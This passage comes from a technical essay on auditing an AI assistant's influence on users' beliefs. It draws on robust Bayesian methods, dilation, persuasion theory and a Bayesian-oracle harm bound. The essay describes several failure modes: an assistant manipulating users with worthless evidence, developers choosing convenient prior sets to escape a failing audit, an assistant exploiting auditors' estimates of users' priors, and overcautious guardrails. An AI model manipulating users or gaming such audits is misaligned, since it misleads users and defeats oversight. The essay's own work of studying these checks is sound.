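- *Fail:* the gap exceeds the tolerance for every combination.
- *Undecided:* some combinations give a gap within the tolerance and others don't.

The table applies these rules with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule gives | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
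| 20% | 3 | 43% | 38% to 48% | Below 38% or above 48% |
| 18% to 22% | 3 | 40% to 46% | 41% to 45% | Below 35% or above 51% |
| 20% | 2 to 4 | 33% to 50% | Never | Below 28% or above 55% |
| 15% to 30% | 2 to 4 | 26% to 63% | Never | Below 21% or above 68% |

In the last two rows, the auditor can still catch serious violations but is too uncertain to ever confirm that the assistant kept the guarantee. To pass, a posterior has to be within 5 points of both ends of the range, which is impossible if the range is more than 10 points wide.

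Better elicitation of priors shrinks the undecided region, and the auditor may not need an exact prior. The user who ended at 60% fails if Bayes' rule could have taken her no higher than 55%. With a likelihood ratio of at most 4, this is true whenever her prior was below 23.4%. She therefore fails if she said beforehand that the supplement had less than a one in five chance of working, assuming she reported her belief accurately. But as the third row shows, she cannot pass, even with a perfectly measured prior, while the likelihood ratio could be anything from 2 to 4.

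The analysis so far treats the range from 2 to 4 as the auditor's uncertainty about a single correct number. The range could instead describe how much reasonable people may differ in reading the message. Under that interpretation, a user who started at 20% and ended anywhere from 33% to 50% would pass. A developer should say in advance which interpretation applies, because the same user's result can be undecided under one and a pass under the other.

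### Ranges that are too wide to use

If the set includes every prior between 0% and 100%, the possible posteriors also cover that whole range, however strong the evidence is. An auditor who does not rule out any priors therefore can never learn what a user should believe.

Small uncertainties about likelihoods also accumulate over many messages. Suppose a user starts at exactly 20% and reads ten messages, each with a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The combined ratio could be anything from 0.11 to 9.3, so her posterior should be between 3% and 70%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor couldn't fail the assistant unless the user's posterior ended above 75%, although no single message could justify a shift of more than about 6 points.

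A stranger problem is that new evidence can widen the range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed this in 1993 and called it dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates it with a coin tossed twice. Each toss has a 50% chance of heads, but we know nothing about how the tosses are related. The second might always match the first, always differ from it, or have nothing to do with it. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will be heads is exactly 50%. After we see the first toss, whether it is heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0% to 100%.

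An assistant of unknown reliability has the same effect. Suppose a user gives a supplement exactly a 50% chance of working, and the auditor knows only that the assistant's verdicts are right between 30% and 90% of the time. (They could be right less than half the time if the assistant is clearing unpopular stock.)

| Assistant's verdict | If it is right 30% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
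| --- | --- | --- |
| "It works" | 30% | 90% |
| "It doesn't work" | 70% | 10% |

The auditor knew exactly what the user should believe before the verdict. Afterwards, the possible posteriors span 60 points, whichever verdict the user hears. Each column still averages to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. But the lowest posterior after "It works" comes from an unreliable assistant, while the lowest after "It doesn't work" comes from a reliable one.

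In a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. We never knew how the verdict was related to the truth, but this didn't matter until a verdict arrived. An auditor can avoid dilation by finding out more about that relationship. If the assistant is right between 70% and 90% of the time, the posterior is 70% to 90% after one verdict and 10% to 30% after the other. Neither range contains 50%, so there is no dilation.

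Dilation can't happen if there are just two hypotheses and the auditor knows the likelihood ratio of every message. A ratio above 1 raises both ends of the range and a ratio below 1 lowers both, so the new range can't contain the old one. With more hypotheses, whether dilation can happen depends on the set of priors. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that contamination sets can dilate some claims about a continuous quantity however small ε is. Among sets that surround a uniform distribution symmetrically, only those with bounded density ratios never dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the claims people care about, and advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

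More evidence doesn't always help, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can persist in some models as the amount of data grows without limit. More elicitation helps only if the user has an exact prior that the auditor hasn't measured precisely. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish this from a belief that is itself indeterminate, which further questions can't make more precise. People whose answers change within seconds may have indeterminate beliefs.

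### Can the auditor discard some of the possibilities?

Maximum likelihood updating can narrow a range by keeping only the combinations of prior and likelihood that made the observed message most probable. Full Bayesian updating applies every likelihood in the set to every prior. Lin and Payró (2024) compare the two rules in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*.

The choice between them can decide an audit. Suppose a user started at 20%, and the auditor can't rule out either of two accounts of how often the assistant mentions a trial:

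| Account | If it works | If it doesn't | Overall chance of the message | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 22% | 27% |

Full Bayesian updating keeps both accounts, so whether a user who ends at 60% passes is undecided. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the second account, under which she fails by 33 points. The difference between 20% and 22% is far too small to justify discarding the first account after one message.

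Nor can the auditor recover the set of likelihoods from the range of beliefs it produces. In an example from Lin and Payró, a person starts at 50%. One signal could take her anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%, and the other anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%. Two quite different sets of sources fit these ranges. Here are the sources at the ends of each set, with the signals as favourable and unfavourable reports on a supplement:

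| Source | Favourable report if it works / doesn't | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set, one end | 62.5% / 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| First set, other end | 87.5% / 12.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Second set, one end | 93.75% / 56.25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Second set, other end | 43.75% / 6.25% | 87.5% | 37.5% |

If a source's good news is strong evidence, its bad news is also strong evidence in the first set but weak evidence in the second. An auditor who saw only the two ranges couldn't tell these sets apart, so an ambiguity like the one between priors and likelihoods also arises for sets.

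### Persuading someone whose prior is unknown

Economists have studied sets of priors from the persuader's side. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's standard model of Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a plan for how messages will depend on the truth. The receiver knows the plan, applies Bayes' rule and acts. The sender normally knows the receiver's prior. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022), the sender knows only that the prior lies in a contamination set, and judges each plan by the prior in that set that is worst *for the sender*.

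With two hypotheses, the worst prior is always the lowest one. Suppose users buy a supplement if they are at least 50% confident that it works. The seller recommends every supplement that works, and as many useless ones as possible without losing the sale. The table shows what happens to a user with a prior of 30%.

| What the seller knows | Useless products recommended | Likelihood ratio | User's belief after a recommendation |
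| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her prior is 30% | 43% | 2.3 | 50% |
| Her prior is between 15% and 30% | 18% | 5.7 | 71% |

A seller who doesn't know the user's prior has to convince a user at 15%, so the recommendation is much better evidence. Kosterina proves that receivers strictly prefer an ignorant sender to one who knows their prior exactly. But making an already ignorant sender more ignorant can hurt both sender and receiver. When there are many states, the sender hedges by recommending its preferred action in more of them, though less often in each. In Kosterina's courtroom example, a judge may then convict some completely innocent defendants whom a prosecutor who knew more about the judge's prior would have let go.

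The worst case is also harder to find when there are more than two states. Kosterina gives an example with states 0, 1 and 2, in which the receiver acts only if the expected state is at least 1.6. One possible prior splits its weight equally between states 1 and 2, and another splits it equally between states 0 and 2. The first prior is worse for the sender if the sender recommends acting in states 1 and 2, but the second is worse if the sender recommends acting in states 0 and 2. An auditor with several hypotheses would similarly have to search the set of priors again for every message.

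Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, assume that the sender knows the prior but not what else the receiver might learn. In their example, a defendant has a 50% chance of being innocent, 25% of having committed a misdemeanour and 25% of having committed a felony. The judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least two thirds. A prosecutor who expects no other evidence says "guilty" about every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones, which raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly two thirds. But if a hostile witness occasionally reveals a felony, the witness's silence in other cases lowers that belief to just below the threshold, and the judge acquits. The cautious prosecutor always reveals innocence, but doesn't separate misdemeanours from felonies.

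*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) derives the set of priors from behaviour. Suppose a court convicts 40% of defendants, and convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prior probability of guilt could be as low as 20%, if half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, or as high as 70%, if all of the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were. Nobody chose this set for convenience, which is an advantage, but it is too wide for an audit, because a message with a likelihood ratio of 6 would lead to a posterior anywhere from 60% to 93%.

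### Whose worst case?

The methods in these papers protect the sender against an unfavorable receiver, while an auditor needs to protect the receiver. The two worst cases can involve different people. Suppose the seller's assistant sends its worthless message to users with priors between 15% and 30%, who all update as if its likelihood ratio were 6. The seller's worst case is the user at 15%, who becomes only just willing to buy, while the auditor's is the user at 29%, whose belief ends 42 percentage points too high.

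Newer work mostly keeps the sender's point of view. Parakhonyak and Sobolev's *Persuasion without Priors* (2022) studies a sender who minimizes regret, the payoff lost by not knowing the receiver's prior and preferences. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) considers both regret and the sender's worst payoff when the receiver's preferences are uncertain. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) sets out axioms for a sender who fears that the receiver will get additional information.

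A few papers consider the receiver's worst case. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the receiver commits in advance to a rule for responding to a strategic sender. A sophisticated receiver in *Causal Persuasion* (2026) judges each action by the worst outcome under any model that fits the data. These rules protect the receiver's decisions but don't limit how far her beliefs can be from the accurate posterior.

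A more basic mismatch is that receivers in the standard model are Bayesians who know exactly how the sender chooses messages. Every message therefore passes both the subjective and the accurate standard, even when the sender designed it to sell as many useless products as possible. The theory shows how much a persuader can gain while keeping a Bayesian guarantee, so it is better evidence about the guarantee's limits than about how to check it.

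Receivers who don't follow Bayes' rule have less protection. A Bayesian who knows the sender's process can't lose on average from receiving more information, since she could always ignore it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) shows that a sender who misjudges a receiver's bias can leave her better off or accidentally push her into bad decisions.

A sender who doesn't know the prior may also learn it quickly. Li and Lin (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, show how a platform can learn its users' prior from their actions. Their simplest method is a binary search. To test whether users' prior is at least 20%, the platform sends a message with a likelihood ratio of 4. A user who buys at 50% confidence will buy if her prior is at least 20%. The platform then raises or lowers its guess and tries again. Seven such tests narrow the prior to within one percentage point.

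The method assumes that all users share one prior, that this prior matches the true frequencies, and that users understand the messages perfectly. An auditor could use it under the same assumptions. But a seller who knows users' priors can persuade them with weaker evidence, so a developer should keep an auditor's estimates of those priors away from the assistant and its training data.

### A bound over plausible theories

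In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose the kind of certificate an auditor needs. They want an AI system to reject an action if it could be too harmful under at least one plausible theory of the world. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. An action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks it is.

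Their system starts with a prior over theories and updates it as data arrive. To decide which theories remain plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a share α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are five theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Running total | Chance of harm it predicts |
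| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 2% |
| C | 15% | 95% | 5% |
| D | 4% | 99% | 40% |
| E | 1% | 100% | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the set is A, B and C, because D falls short of the 9.9% probability it would need to be included. The bound on harm is then 5%. With α = 0.03, the set includes D and the bound rises to 40%. Averaging over all five theories would give 4.4%, which could be badly wrong if D is true.

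If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Data generated by the true theory are unlikely ever to count heavily against it, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. For 95% confidence in the bound when the true theory has a prior of 1%, α has to be below 0.0005. In the example, an α that small would include all five theories and give a bound of 90%.

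Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper bound. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and conversations aren't independent observations from a fixed source.

They tested the method on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the run. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With middling values of α, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories.

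In the case of influence, each theory would describe a user's prior, how she interprets messages and how the assistant actually produces them. Harm would mean leaving her more than 5 points from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. The assistant would withhold a message if the chance of harm were too high under any plausible theory. Unlike an audit of the logs, this check happens before the user reads the message.

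A free likelihood still makes some theories impossible to tell apart. Suppose one theory says that a user started at 20% and treated a message as having a likelihood ratio of 6, while another says that she started at 43% and used a ratio of 2. Both predict that she ends at 60%. If the message's true ratio is 2, she is 27 points too high under the first theory and exactly right under the second. Data on where users end up can't favour either theory, so their relative probabilities never change. The bound accounts for this by keeping the more worrying theory, as long as that theory began with enough weight. But the bound also never becomes less cautious, so the assistant might have to withhold many harmless messages. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution among the open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities and the danger that a system will find loopholes in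 an imperfect estimate of risk.

### Who should choose the set?

All these guarantees assume that the truth is in the set. Bengio and colleagues' theorem requires the true theory to start with a probability above zero, and a range of posteriors means little if the user's real prior is outside the range of priors. Whoever chooses the set can therefore influence the verdict. Suppose a user goes from 20% to 60% after the seller's worthless message, and the tolerance is 5 points:

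| Priors allowed | Likelihood ratios allowed | Bayes' rule gives | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% to 22% | 0.8 to 1.25 | 15% to 26% | Fail |
| 20% | 5 to 6 | 56% to 60% | Pass |
| 5% to 60% | 1 to 10 | 5% to 94% | Undecided |

A developer who wants a pass can choose a narrow set around a convenient likelihood ratio, as in the second row, and one who only wants to avoid a fail can choose a wide set and call it scientific caution. The assistant in the third row could manipulate most of its users, and the developer could still announce that an audit under very conservative assumptions had found no violations.

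Counting undecided cases as passes gives the developer a reason to choose wide sets, and counting them as fails gives it a reason to choose narrow ones. The developer should therefore publish the share of conversations with each verdict. An independent auditor should choose the sets before seeing the logs, using a sample of users' priors and repeated runs of the assistant. The auditor can then test the set of priors on new users. If the auditor expects the set to contain 95% of users' priors but 30% of new users report priors outside it, the set is too narrow. The auditor can't run a similar test for users' own likelihoods unless somebody measures those as well.

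The auditor can also publish the likelihood ratio at which the verdict would change. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a user who ends at 60% has moved too far if Bayes' rule gives less than 55%, which happens when her prior odds times the likelihood ratio is below 1.22. If she started at 20%, she moved too far unless the message had a likelihood ratio of at least 4.9. This threshold depends only on her starting and final beliefs and the tolerance, so a developer can't shift it by choosing a different set. Readers can then judge whether one favourable trial could have a likelihood ratio that high when the assistant can find a favourable trial for almost anything.
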